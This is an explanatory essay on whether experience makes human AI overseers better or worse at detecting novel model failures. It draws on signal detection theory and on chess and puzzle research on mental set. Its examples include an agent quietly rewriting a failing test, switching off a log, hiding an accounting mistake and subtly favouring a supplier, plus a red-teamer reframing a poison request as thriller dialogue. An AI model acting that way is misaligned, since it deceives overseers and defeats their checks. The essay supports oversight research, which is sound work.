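# Do experienced AI overseers become worse at spotting new kinds of model failure?

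## AI overseers, new kinds of failure, and how experience might affect detection

An AI overseer is a person who tests, labels, reviews or approves what an AI model does. AI companies employ overseers to find faults in a model before its release and to monitor it afterwards. People who use an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) also do some oversight when the agent asks for permission. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when they see a risk, and measures its success by the reduction in harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

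Months or years of overseeing AI models should mostly help people spot the kinds of fault they already know. It is less clear whether that experience helps them spot new kinds. An overseer who knows forty ways a model can go wrong may check only for those and miss the forty-first. Or the same overseer may know sound work so well that the forty-first stands out at once. Psychologists have theories that support each possibility, and the two lead to opposite advice about whom to choose as overseers.

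### Four overseers and their tasks

A red-teamer tries to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault before anyone else finds it. Typically, a red-teamer might ask a chat model how to make a poison, first directly and later by presenting the request as dialogue for a thriller. An annotator labels or rates data or model outputs, often for training or evaluation, and might mark the better of two answers to a question about drug doses. A safety reviewer might read transcripts in which a model kept a simulated company's books and decide whether the model ever hid a mistake. A developer supervising a coding agent approves or refuses its requests for permission, such as a request to run a command that will rewrite a database table. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, stress that this last position is awkward because the developer is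 supposed to police the agent while trying to get a job done with it.

Unlike annotators, reviewers and developers, who judge the cases they receive, red-teamers have to produce a failure before they can judge it. Experience could therefore narrow both the attacks they think of trying and the outputs they recognise as failures.

Some overseers also cannot detect certain faults, however good they are. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person checks single outputs as they appear, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches a system's behaviour across many tasks. If an agent slightly favours one supplier when it places orders, a person approving one order at a time has almost no chance of noticing, so missing the bias is not evidence about the overseer's experience.

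### Novel failures and rare ones

A novel failure is a fault of a kind that the overseer has not met and has not been told to look for. Novelty therefore depends on the overseer, unlike rarity, which depends on the model.

Whether a failure is novel depends on what the overseer has already seen or read about, not on how rare it is. If a developer's coding agent deleted the wrong folder once in thousands of sessions, two years ago, that failure is rare, but the developer remembers it and reads every delete command with care. If the same agent then cannot get its code to pass a test and quietly rewrites the test, that failure is novel to this developer the first time, even if other developers see it every week. It stops being novel after that encounter, or after a warning as short as one line in a briefing document. Anyone who wants to study novel failures therefore has to find out what each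 participant has seen and read, because years of service are a poor measure of it.

As a rough test, a failure is a new kind if none of the overseer's usual checks, done properly, would have exposed it. If one of them would have, the miss was a lapse. A made-up citation in a legal brief, for example, is hardly a new kind of fault to an overseer that has caught made-up citations in medical summaries. Some cases will be borderline, but the test separates novel failures, which the overseer has no category for, from rare but known faults, which it has a category for but seldom needs to use.

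### Three things that "experience" can mean

Domain expertise is general knowledge and skill in a field, which a person can apply to different systems. Familiarity is repeated contact with one particular system, site or producer. Practice at oversight tasks, such as reading transcripts, comparing answers and judging requests for permission, falls between the two.

An overseer can easily have domain expertise, practice at rating or familiarity with the model without having all three. A cardiologist who started last week as an annotator of medical answers has deep domain expertise but no practice at rating and no familiarity with the model. A person who has rated outputs for six years at several firms has a lot of practice but perhaps no medical knowledge. A programmer who has worked with one coding agent every day for a year is familiar with that agent's usual behavior and mistakes. *Design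 Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes part of this distinction by separating domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who have trained to detect AI failures.

Skill gained through practice can be narrow. *Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) describes masters of mental arithmetic who calculate on an imagined abacus. They could repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards, but their memory for letters or names of fruit was ordinary. Similarly, an annotator who is excellent at judging one kind of output could be only average at judging another.

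Experts may also overestimate how well their domain expertise transfers. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need solid domain knowledge to step in when automation fails, but they also report that experts rely too heavily on AI, especially in work slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If familiarity with one model dulls an overseer, a manager can move the overseer to another model and lose little. If domain expertise is the cause, the move won't help, because the expertise goes with the overseer, and only someone from outside the field would help. A manager cannot choose between these remedies using a study that records only "years of experience". Years of experience also differ from skill. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that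 expertise shows in superior performance that a person can reproduce, and many people work for years without reaching that level.

### Noticing less and objecting less

An overseer who lets more faults through may have stopped noticing them, or may still notice them but have stopped objecting. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, distinguishes these cases by measuring sensitivity and criterion separately. Sensitivity (d') is how well the overseer can tell faulty work from sound work. The criterion (c) is how much evidence the overseer needs before objecting. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who oversee AI, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to language models acting as overseers.

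The model behind these terms is simple. Every case leaves the overseer with some degree of suspicion, which can be treated as a number. The numbers for sound cases form a bell curve centred on −d'/2, those for faulty cases form a bell curve of the same width centred on +d'/2, and the unit is the standard deviation of either curve. The overseer flags a case when its number is above c. Let H be the hit rate, the share of faulty cases that the overseer flags, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of sound cases that the overseer flags. Let z be the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a proportion into a distance from the mean, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. Then z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other isolates the sensitivity, and adding them isolates the criterion:

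d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose a new overseer flags 80% of faulty cases and 20% of sound ones, and a year later flags 60% of faulty cases and 8% of sound ones. Misses have doubled from 20% of faults to 40%, but the overseer can still tell faulty cases from sound ones almost as well as before, since d' was 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and is now 0.25 + 1.41 = 1.66. The overseer now wants more evidence before objecting, as shown by the rise in c from 0 to about 0.58. If one case in ten is faulty, approvals rise from 74% of all cases to about 87%.

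The last row below adds an overseer who also misses 40% of faults, but for the other reason.

| Overseer | H | F | d' | c | Cases approved, if 10% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 74% |
| After a year, objecting less | 0.60 | 0.08 | 1.66 | 0.58 | 87% |
| After a year, noticing less | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 58% |

The two veterans miss the same number of faults, but their approval rates move in opposite directions, so approval rates alone are a poor measure of vigilance. When developers approve more of an agent's code as they gain experience, they may have become less vigilant, but the agent may also have improved, or they may have learned to give it easier jobs.

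Objecting less is sometimes right. With faults in one case out of ten, the starting criterion of 0 minimizes total harm only if a missed fault does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. A criterion of 0.58 suits a ratio of about three and a half. A newcomer who flags everything odd may be too strict for the job, and it is reasonable to become less strict after a year of false alarms. But the overseer learns how strict to be from the faults that came to light. Nobody knows how common a novel failure is or how much harm it will do, so a criterion that suits the known faults may be badly wrong for it.

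Hit rates usually combine all faults, which can hide a decline in detecting novel ones. Suppose nine in ten faults are of a known kind. Over a year, an overseer's hit rate rises from 80% to 90% on known faults but falls from 80% to 30% on novel ones. The combined hit rate still rises from 80% to 84%, and if false alarms stay at 20%, the calculated d' rises too, so the overseer appears to have improved. To see the decline, a researcher has to score novel faults separately. If hits fall only on novel faults while false alarms stay steady, the overseer has become less sensitive to that kind of fault, because a stricter demand for evidence would have reduced hits on known faults too.

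### Why experience might blunt detection

Mental set, or the Einstellung effect, is the tendency of a known solution, once it comes to mind, to block the search for a better one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet found the effect even in strong chess players, and their paper *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010) traces it to attention. When a situation looks familiar, people recall the knowledge they usually use to deal with it. That knowledge directs their eyes towards whatever fits it and away from the rest, so they keep finding support for their first idea while sincerely believing that they are still looking for a better one.

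In AI oversight, the danger is greatest when a case contains something the experienced overseer recognises. For example, a developer might spot the agent's usual mistake, a missing check on user input, and follow it through the file, but miss that the agent has switched off a log four lines further down. Psychologists use a related term, inattentional blindness, for failing to notice something plainly visible while attending to another task. Bilalić and colleagues see a parallel in radiographers who find one abnormality and then tend to miss others.

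Mental set should impair veterans only when something in a case looks familiar. Researchers could test this by planting the same novel fault in two versions of a case, one with a familiar fault nearby and one without. If veterans miss the novel fault mainly when the familiar one is present, and newcomers who do not know the familiar fault find the novel one equally often in both versions, mental set is affecting the veterans. If veterans do equally well on both versions, mental set is either absent or too weak to worry about.

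Cognitive entrenchment lasts longer. Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, defines it as a high level of stability in a person's domain schemas, the organised knowledge they use to sort things in a field into types. An entrenched safety reviewer has a settled list of the ways models deceive and assigns each new oddity to the closest match, even without a decoy. Dane argues that entrenchment depends on the task environment and on where people direct their attention, as well as on expertise, and that people can get round its drawbacks.

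This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to refute, because a defender can always attribute a veteran's flexibility to something stimulating in the veteran's surroundings. A fair test would classify the surroundings before anyone looks at the results, then compare equally experienced reviewers, some of whom have worked on one unchanging kind of case and some on many. If the theory is right, the first group should be slower to accept a new category of fault. Equal speed in both groups would count against the role of the environment, and if both were as quick as newcomers, there would be little sign of entrenchment.

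Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein raise a similar concern in economics. They model when people who attend to only part of the available information notice that something is wrong, and they use the model to explain why fresh eyes are valuable in organisations. An experienced person can stay mistaken however much evidence there is, if the evidence is in information they have stopped checking.

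Habituation, which does not require expertise, is a weakening response to repeated exposure, in this case a decline in scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" in people who supervise agents: users face a steady stream of almost entirely harmless prompts and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Habituation should lower scrutiny for known and novel faults alike, and lower it further the more prompts a person has answered. Scrutiny should recover, at least partly, after a break or a change of task. If hit rates stayed steady on known faults but fell on novel ones, that would point away from habituation and towards one of the theories about knowledge. Short review times are only weak evidence of habituation, because skilled people also work quickly.

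In signal-detection terms, habituation could raise an overseer's criterion or lower their sensitivity (d'). An overseer who reads every prompt but has grown tired of refusing has a higher criterion. One who no longer reads the prompts approves sound and faulty requests at the same rate, so their d' is zero.

Mitchell and colleagues add a slower process. They argue that long use of AI erodes the abilities that oversight needs. They draw on the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge set out in 1983: the more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work, and the less able the operator is to step in when the machine fails. Their position paper reviews earlier work and does not measure this effect in overseers, but it gives a reason to do so. A natural test is to have developers who have supervised an agent for a year do the same programming without it. If they do it as well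 as they did before they began supervising, their trouble in spotting faults has some other source.

### Why experience might sharpen detection

The most developed case that experience helps people detect problems comes from research on people who do dangerous work. Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004), in *Problem detection*, reviewed more than a thousand incidents, mostly from earlier interviews with nurses, firefighters, naval officers, weather forecasters and others, to learn how people first come to suspect that something is wrong. In one case, an experienced nurse was training a new one on a ward for newborn babies when she walked past an incubator and noticed that the baby's skin was mottled and an unusual colour. She then found that the baby's temperature had fallen over four readings and that a heel prick from some minutes earlier was still bleeding. She recognised sepsis and immediately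 fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics. The trainee could see the same signs, but had responded to the falling temperature by turning up the heat.

The story of the experienced nurse is weaker support than it appears for the claim that experience helps with *novel* failures, because sepsis was a kind of trouble she already knew. Klein and colleagues say she succeeded because she already had the idea of a septic baby available, and that the trainee failed for lack of it. If anything, the case shows how badly people do when they lack the relevant category, and a veteran facing a truly novel failure is in the trainee's position.

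In another of their cases, a naval commander in the 1991 Gulf War received a report that an Exocet missile was heading roughly his way. He prepared his crew to defend the ship, then noticed that none of the other ships nearby was reporting the missile, as they all should have been. He concluded that the report was probably wrong, and it was. He knew how things normally go, and a gap in the normal pattern was enough to make him doubt the report. This mechanism could carry over to new failures, because a person can learn what is typical from sound cases alone, which are always plentiful, and then notice a departure without having a name for it.

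Scientists seem to treat departures this way. In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton observed researchers analysing their own data and found that the researchers paid more attention to anomalies than to expected results, both immediately and over time. This kind of observation can show how people respond to anomalies they notice, but it can't reveal the anomalies that everyone present missed.

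If veterans spot faults because they know what to expect, their advantage over newcomers should be largest when a fault breaks the usual pattern, and clearest when something is missing, such as a step the agent always takes but this time skipped. They should have little or no advantage when the faulty output looks typical. That would be a problem for AI oversight, because language models write fluently whether or not they are right, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent style as a sign of accuracy. If veterans did no better than newcomers even on faults that visibly break the pattern, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

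Overseers must also interpret what they notice correctly. Klein and colleagues concede that experts may be more prone than others to fixate on a first explanation, because they are better equipped to explain away whatever does not fit. Another nurse they describe was caring for a pale, shaky baby, and a quick test kept showing acceptable blood sugar. She distrusted the test, repeated it several times, still distrusted it, and eventually had a laboratory measure the level, which was dangerously low. She was right to explain the readings away. But a nuclear plant operator who explains away a correct alarm is doing much the same thing, and we can distinguish expertise from fixation only by the outcome.

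Klein and colleagues predict from this, counterintuitively, that decisive evidence may have less effect if several minor anomalies came before it. They suggest that each anomaly a person explains away may strengthen that person's commitment to the wrong picture. An overseer who has repeatedly excused an agent's small oddities may therefore be slower to react to a serious one.

They also report that in studies of emergencies at industrial plants, new personnel who came in partway through often found the problem that the people on duty had missed. The newcomers did not share the mindset of the people on duty, but nothing suggests that they lacked knowledge of the plant. They also arrived when more evidence was available. The finding therefore suggests that long immersion in one situation, which is closer to familiarity, can hurt detection, but it is not evidence against domain expertise.

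Practice could also help simply by freeing attention. A new annotator has to keep the rating guidelines in mind while reading. After thousands of items, applying them becomes automatic, which leaves the annotator attention for whatever the guidelines omit. Hatano and Inagaki treat this freed capacity as only a starting point, since people *may* use it to ask why a procedure works, but many never do. Researchers could test the idea by giving veterans a second task while they rate, such as remembering numbers. If spare attention was what let them catch novel faults, their advantage over newcomers should shrink. If it doesn't, they were using the spare attention for something else, or their advantage had another source.

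Hatano and Inagaki's best-known distinction concerns what people do with the spare capacity. Routine experts are fast, accurate and automatic as long as conditions stay the same. Adaptive experts also understand why their methods work, and can change them when conditions change. For example, an amateur who follows instructions in a greenhouse with automatic temperature control can become very good at growing flowers without learning anything about the plants, while a farmer who faces different weather every year has to learn about the plants to get a crop.

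Hatano and Inagaki suggest that three circumstances affect whether people learn to adapt their methods, and each has a counterpart in AI oversight. Varied material forces people to adjust, so a red-teamer who tests a different model every month is better placed to adapt than an annotator who uses the same form on the same kind of output all year. High stakes for the individual discourage experimenting. College students who expected their translation of a letter to be evaluated spent longer looking up words and did less to infer what the letter implied, and an annotator whose pay depends on agreeing with colleagues has a similar reason to avoid experimenting. Finally, people pick up the habits of their group, which may value understanding or speed.

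They described these ideas as speculation, in a paper about child development. Still, the ideas clearly imply that overseers with equal years of experience should differ in how well they catch novel failures, depending on the variety, pressure and habits of the workplace where they gained that experience. If those conditions made no difference, the distinction between routine and adaptive experts would not help anyone run an oversight team.

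### When intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein largely admired expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career exposing its errors. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) to find out where they disagreed, and they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition is reliable only where the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and people have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders and nurses work under such conditions to a fair degree. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't, so experience makes them more confident but not more skilled.

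Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he infected them and made his predictions come true. Kahneman and Klein also point out that people can be skilled at only some parts of their job. Auditors, for instance, can be expert with hard figures such as money owed by customers but much less so with signs of fraud.

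Oversight of AI looks uneven by this standard. A red-teamer learns within seconds whether an attack worked. This feedback is excellent, but it covers only the attacks the red-teamer thought of. An annotator may learn only whether other annotators agreed, and if they all missed the same fault, they all score well. A developer who approves a harmful command may find out within a minute, when the program crashes, or may never find out. Cues can also stop working when a new version of the model behaves differently.

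If Kahneman and Klein are right, years of experience should matter much less than the feedback overseers receive on their judgments. Overseers who regularly learn what they missed should get better at spotting those kinds of fault, while those who don't should become more confident without improving. It would count against this account if veterans who had never received useful feedback reliably outperformed newcomers, or if good feedback over a long period in a stable setting brought no improvement.

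Overseers have had no feedback on a new kind of failure, so they cannot have learned to recognise it. The only skill that could help is a sense of what is typical. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to see that a situation is anomalous as a mark of real expertise, but they are much less hopeful about people's ability to judge their own intuitions. A veteran's assurance that nothing is wrong is therefore weak evidence, and asking veterans whether they would spot a new kind of failure is a poor way to find out.

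### Why veterans and newcomers are hard to compare

The obvious way to study the effect of experience is to compare how many new kinds of failure experienced overseers and newcomers catch, but this comparison can make experience look more or less harmful than it is.

Comparing veteran annotators with new ones can mislead because the veterans are only those who stayed. For example, suppose a team of ten new annotators has five who catch 90% of faults and five who catch 60%, for an average of 75%. Over two years, the better five leave because they get bored or are promoted. The remaining veterans average 60%, while a new intake just like the original averages 75%. Two years of labelling then appears to lower detection by 15 percentage points, though nobody's performance has changed. If the firm had instead dismissed the weaker five, experience would wrongly appear to raise detection by 15 points.

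Veterans may also get the harder cases, which could give them a lower overall catch rate than newcomers even if they are better at catching both easy and hard faults. Suppose a veteran catches 90% of easy faults and 60% of hard ones, while a newcomer catches 80% and 50%. If hard faults make up four-fifths of the veteran's load and one-fifth of the newcomer's, the veteran catches 66% overall and the newcomer 74%.

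Ordinary work records contain only the faults that somebody eventually found, so a failure that every overseer missed looks like a sound case that was correctly approved. Researchers can't calculate a hit rate without a set of cases whose faults they already know, and without a hit rate they can't separate sensitivity from criterion.

Ideally, researchers would randomly assign people to become experts. Hatano and Inagaki note that this is impossible for the highest levels of skill, which take thousands of hours to acquire. Familiarity with a particular AI system is much easier to assign. A researcher could have half of a group of similarly able programmers work with one coding agent for a month and the other half with a different agent, then give all of them the same faulty work from the first agent. Because domain expertise would be roughly equal, any difference between the groups would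 come from familiarity. Randomly distributing cases between veterans and newcomers is easier still and prevents unequal caseloads, but it doesn't correct for differences between the people who stayed in the job and those who left.

Following the same overseers over time deals with that last problem, as long as the researcher also counts the early scores of those who later leave. But the models change during the study, so a fall in detection could mean that the overseers got worse or that the faults got subtler. Testing a new group of beginners at each date, on the same cases as the overseers, would show which. Each round also needs a new kind of failure, because participants will already know about any fault the study has revealed to them.

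## Experiments on experts solving problems that look familiar

A laboratory researcher, unlike someone studying an oversight team's records, knows the right answer in advance and can give the same problem to experts and to weaker performers. Psychologists have studied mental set this way since 1942, starting with the American psychologist Abraham Luchins, who used arithmetic problems about water jugs. In an example from Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, three jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out exactly 100. The solver fills the largest jug, pours off 21 to leave 106, then pours off 3 twice to leave 100.

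Luchins gave his volunteers several problems that they could solve with the same steps. Then he asked for 20 units from jugs that hold 23, 49 and 3. The practised method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 = 20 is shorter. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80% of people missed the shortcut after five practice problems. Missing it meant only a little extra work. The next problem looked similar, but only the short method could solve it, and 64% of them failed, compared with 5% of a control group that skipped the practice problems.

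Luchins showed that five practice problems of one type are enough to create a mental set. That is too little practice to make anyone an expert, so his experiment doesn't show what effect years of skill have.

### How a known checkmate hides a shorter one

Chess allows researchers to study the effect in real experts because every tournament player has a rating that measures skill on a single scale, with an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200. Bilalić and colleagues composed a position in which White can force checkmate in two ways. The first is the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every serious player learns young, in which White sacrifices the queen to make a black piece block its own king's escape. The second takes three moves and is less familiar. In a control position, the researchers moved one black bishop, which prevents the smothered mate but still allows the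 three-move mate.

Thirty-four strong chess players from England and Bosnia tried to find the shortest win while thinking aloud, with no time limit. Those who missed the three-move mate then tried the control position. Another 24 players, of average to good club strength, tried only the control position.

| Class of player | Average rating | Players | Found the short mate with the smothered mate available | Found the short mate in the control position |
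|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 2554 | 6 | 100% | not tested |
| International master | 2443 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 2305 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 2129 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | 8 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | 8 | not tested | 0% |

Every expert who had missed the short mate found it once the bishop had moved, so they had the knowledge they needed. They had also made an effort, since all 34 saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed gave up after a median of 8 or 9 seconds, while those who succeeded took between 7 and 10.

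Bilalić and colleagues expressed the loss in terms of skill by finding weaker players who did about as well without the distraction as the experts did with it. With the distraction, 50% of international masters found the short mate, compared with 63% of Class A players in the control position. Masters (18%) did about as well as Class B players (13%), and candidate masters did as well as Class C players (both 0%). In each pair, the stronger group was rated about three standard deviations, or 600 points, above the weaker one. International masters, for example, are five standard deviations above average, and Class A players are two. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3% of the available points.

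These comparisons rest on small groups. The 50% and 63% are three players out of six and five out of eight, and two groups can both score zero even if their abilities differ. A second experiment gives firmer support. It used 36 new experts, four positions with different themes, and the more natural instruction to find the best move within five minutes. Grandmasters and international masters together found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. These scores roughly matched those of Class A, B and C players on control versions (91%, 66% and 47%), so the loss was again about three standard deviations.

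Other experts did not expect so many players to miss the shorter solution. The researchers showed 12 strong players both solutions to the first position and asked how many of their peers would find the shorter one. They predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find it, but the true figures were 18% and 0%. Overseers who already know about a fault may similarly overestimate how many of their colleagues would have caught it.

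### Whether greater skill protects

Bilalić and colleagues concluded that stronger chess players suffer less from inflexibility. In the first experiment, the odds of finding the short checkmate fell by a factor of 3.67 for each 100-point drop in rating. They argue that the way to avoid inflexibility is to acquire more expertise.

How much skill protected players depends on the measure. When the smothered mate was also available, the share of players who found the shorter mate fell by 50 percentage points among international masters, 82 among masters and 100 among candidate masters, which suggests that skill protects. But measured in standard deviations, all three groups declined by about the same amount, and only the grandmasters were unaffected. Stronger players also found the short mate faster in the control position, where international masters needed 23 seconds on average, masters 44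 and candidate masters 120. Stronger players may therefore have done better because they knew the rarer pattern well, not because they were better at letting go of a first idea.

The second experiment partly addresses this concern. Some experts saw the best move immediately, and the top group did so most often. But in three of the four positions, the researchers could also count how often players found the best move after not seeing it immediately. The top group found it in 11 of 12 such attempts, masters in 13 of 24 and candidate masters in 11 of 32. Stronger players therefore recovered more often. Bilalić and colleagues still credit knowledge for much of the recovery, because it guides the search and helps a player judge whether a plan is good enough.

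A third experiment tried to reduce differences in knowledge by recruiting 12 specialists in one chess opening. In the first position, a standard plan works. In the second, a bishop stands on a different square, and specialists know that the plan then fails. In the third, the bishop is still on that square, but a knight has also moved, and the plan works again. All 12 solved the first two positions. Four of the five grandmasters solved the third, and none of the seven other players did. Most of them considered the right plan and rejected it.

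Here the players were held back by an exception they had learned correctly. An AI overseer could make the same mistake after learning that a suspicious entry in an agent's log is harmless whenever a certain setting is on. If something else about the agent changes, the setting may no longer explain the entry, but the overseer may keep dismissing it.

The familiar solution made experts do much worse than they otherwise would have, but none of these experiments shows them doing worse than less skilled players. Bilalić and colleagues also gave the original position, with both mates available, to several players below candidate master, and all of them missed the short mate.

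### How the first idea holds attention

Players who missed the short mate said that they had looked for it. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) checked this in *Why good thoughts block better ones* by recording where players looked on the board. They gave some of a new group of candidate masters the position with both mates and gave the others the control position. None of the players given the position with both mates found the short one, while everyone given the control position did.

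The players said and believed that they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares and pieces of the smothered mate. In the control position, players at first looked about equally at squares that mattered for the short mate and squares that did not, then concentrated on the important ones shortly before they announced the answer. Only five players faced the position with both mates, according to Scientific American. When the researchers told them afterwards that the short mate had been there, one refused to believe it: "I would have noticed such a simple solution."

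The first idea also slowed players down after it had stopped being useful. Bilalić and colleagues report that players who came fresh to the control position solved it in 37 seconds on average, while comparable players who had first worked on the almost identical position with both mates took 78 seconds.

In these positions the familiar solution was good, so the players did not have to abandon it. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested what happens when it is bad. They tracked the eyes of 17 experts and 17 novices, who were unrated but active club players. Each player had up to three minutes to choose White's best move in each of 12 positions. Eight were fillers to disguise the purpose of the experiment. In the other four, one corner of the board resembled a well-known checkmate pattern, but the checkmate did not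 quite work and the best move was elsewhere. The tempting move in the corner was good but not best in one of these positions and a blunder in the other three.

Experts recognised the pattern faster. Their eyes reached the corner after 407 milliseconds on average, compared with 719 for novices. When the tempting move was good, 8 of the 17 players in each group chose it. When it was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it, and both groups gradually looked away from the corner. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that when the familiar move is a blunder, players see that it fails and keep searching.

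The contrast is less secure than it looks, because it depends on a single position where the tempting move was good, and every player saw that position before the three where it was a blunder. Sheridan and Reingold also point out that time spent looking at a region is an imperfect sign of fixation, because experts who found the best move kept glancing back at the corner, apparently to work out how that move would affect the pieces there.

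In one position from Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment, the familiar move leads to a forced loss. Yet players scored lower on this position than on any other in the set, and only 13% of candidate masters found the best move. People seem to abandon a bad first idea only if they can see that it is bad, as they could in Sheridan and Reingold's positions, where a defending piece visibly spoiled the checkmate. Likewise, a developer who blames an agent's error on the wrong cause will probably look further only if the error soon returns.

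### Whether experts ever do worse than novices

The best-known evidence that knowledge can make people do worse than those who know less comes from three experiments on baseball knowledge. In *Expertise as mental set*, Wiley (1998) tested whether knowing about the sport would mislead people in word puzzles. Each puzzle gives three words and asks for a fourth that forms a familiar phrase with each of them. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese".

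*Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (Wiley, 1997) describes two experiments from the same doctoral research. Participants saw three words and had to find a fourth that goes with all of them. Some puzzles began with words that suggest a baseball term. "Plate" and "broken" both go with "home", as in home plate, so the answer to "plate, broken, rest" is "home". But if the third word is "shot", "home" doesn't fit, and the answer is "glass". The words appeared one at a time, so participants had several seconds to settle on "home".

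In the first experiment, 24 students solved the puzzles and then took a 45-question baseball test. The 12 who scored at least 15 counted as knowledgeable. Both groups solved half of the neutral puzzles. Each student also had five misleading puzzles, of which the knowledgeable group solved 15% (about 9 of 60) and the others 40% (about 24 of 60). The knowledgeable group also gave more wrong answers related to baseball, on 31% of misleading puzzles compared with 11% for the others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

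The second experiment, with 40 people, found a similar gap: the knowledgeable group solved 27% of the misleading puzzles and the less knowledgeable group solved 46%. Half of the participants first did a supposed memory task that planted the wrong answers in their minds. This lowered the less knowledgeable group's score to 32%, close to the knowledgeable group's score, which did not fall. Wiley's explanation is that knowledgeable people already had the wrong answers in mind.

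Everyone then tried the puzzles again, either immediately or after ten minutes of other work. Among people who had not done the memory task, the less knowledgeable group solved 21% of the misleading puzzles they had previously missed if they took a break, and 7% if they did not. The knowledgeable group solved 11% with a break and 12% without one. Wiley suggests that a break lets people forget a recently suggested idea, whereas people whose own knowledge led them to the wrong answer think of it again as soon as they see the puzzle. If that holds for AI oversight, a break would do little for an overseer whose wrong idea comes from domain expertise. But each condition had only about five people.

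Later work gives the baseball result limited support. Ricks, Turley-Ames and Wiley (2006), in *Effects of Working Memory Capacity on a Remote Associates Task*, randomly gave 120 students either misleading baseball puzzles or puzzles whose answer was the baseball term. Baseball knowledge should have hurt performance on the misleading puzzles relative to the others. The estimated effect was in that direction but was not statistically significant. Wiley and Jolly (2003), in *When two heads are better than one expert*, had students solve the puzzles in pairs. Seven pairs in which both partners knew a lot about baseball solved about 6 of 10 misleading puzzles, the same as seven pairs in which neither did. Perhaps saying a misleading word such as "home" aloud helped people discard it, or perhaps the disadvantage was smaller than it first appeared.

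Bilalić and colleagues object that people who know about baseball are not experts in word puzzles, and that Wiley designed the misleading items so that baseball knowledge would hurt their performance. The top score on the baseball test in the first experiment was 32 out of 45, which means few participants were experts even in baseball. The experiments still show that knowledge can suggest a wrong answer that people without it would be less likely to think of.

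Frensch and Sternberg (1989) came closer to testing experts in their own field. They had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Changes to the game's deeper structure troubled experts more than novices, while changes only to its appearance troubled novices more. According to Wiley, the change that gave experts difficulty was to the bidding procedure. The usual explanation is that the experts' procedures had become automatic through practice and were hard to set aside.

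The experts still outperformed the novices in the modified game, as Bilalić and colleagues point out. Their bigger drop is also partly to be expected, since they started from a higher level. Bilalić and colleagues argue that changing the rules creates a new game, in which bridge experts are no longer experts. This is a fair objection to using the study as evidence about expertise in bridge, but it makes the study more relevant to AI oversight. When a developer releases a new version of a model, the overseer's task looks the same but the model may behave differently, as if someone had changed the rules of bridge. The study suggests that experienced overseers would lose part of their advantage after an update but might still do better than newcomers.

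Wiley cites a similar result from Marchant and colleagues (1991). Expert accountants who had just read about a tax law that disallowed some standard business deductions were less likely than novices to apply it correctly. Hecht and Proffitt (1995) reported that waitresses and bartenders judged the angle of the water surface in a tilted container less accurately than people with less experience of serving drinks. But when Vasta and colleagues repeated the study in 1997 with tighter controls, the more experienced people did better, which is a reason for caution about such findings.

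### Diagnosing a fault and noticing one

The chess experiments resemble AI oversight most closely when an overseer already knows that something is wrong and is looking for the cause. Suppose a coding agent writes a program that reports the wrong sales total. The developer recognises a rounding mistake that the agent often makes, corrects it, and sees the total come within a few cents of the expected figure. The agent has also counted one small refund twice, but the developer stops looking because the rounding mistake explains the problem well enough. Finding the smothered mate, which is also a real solution, can similarly keep a chess player from seeing a better one.

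An overseer must first notice that something is wrong, which the chess experiments did not test. The players knew that every position contained something to find, and in the first experiment the researchers asked them for the shortest win. A person who approves an agent's requests gets no such hint, and most requests are harmless. The players searched only briefly even with the hint, so an overseer who has no reason to suspect a second fault might not search at all. The experiments also had no equivalent of sound work that a person could wrongly reject, so they provide no false-alarm rate and cannot show whether experience makes people worse at noticing faults or less inclined to object.

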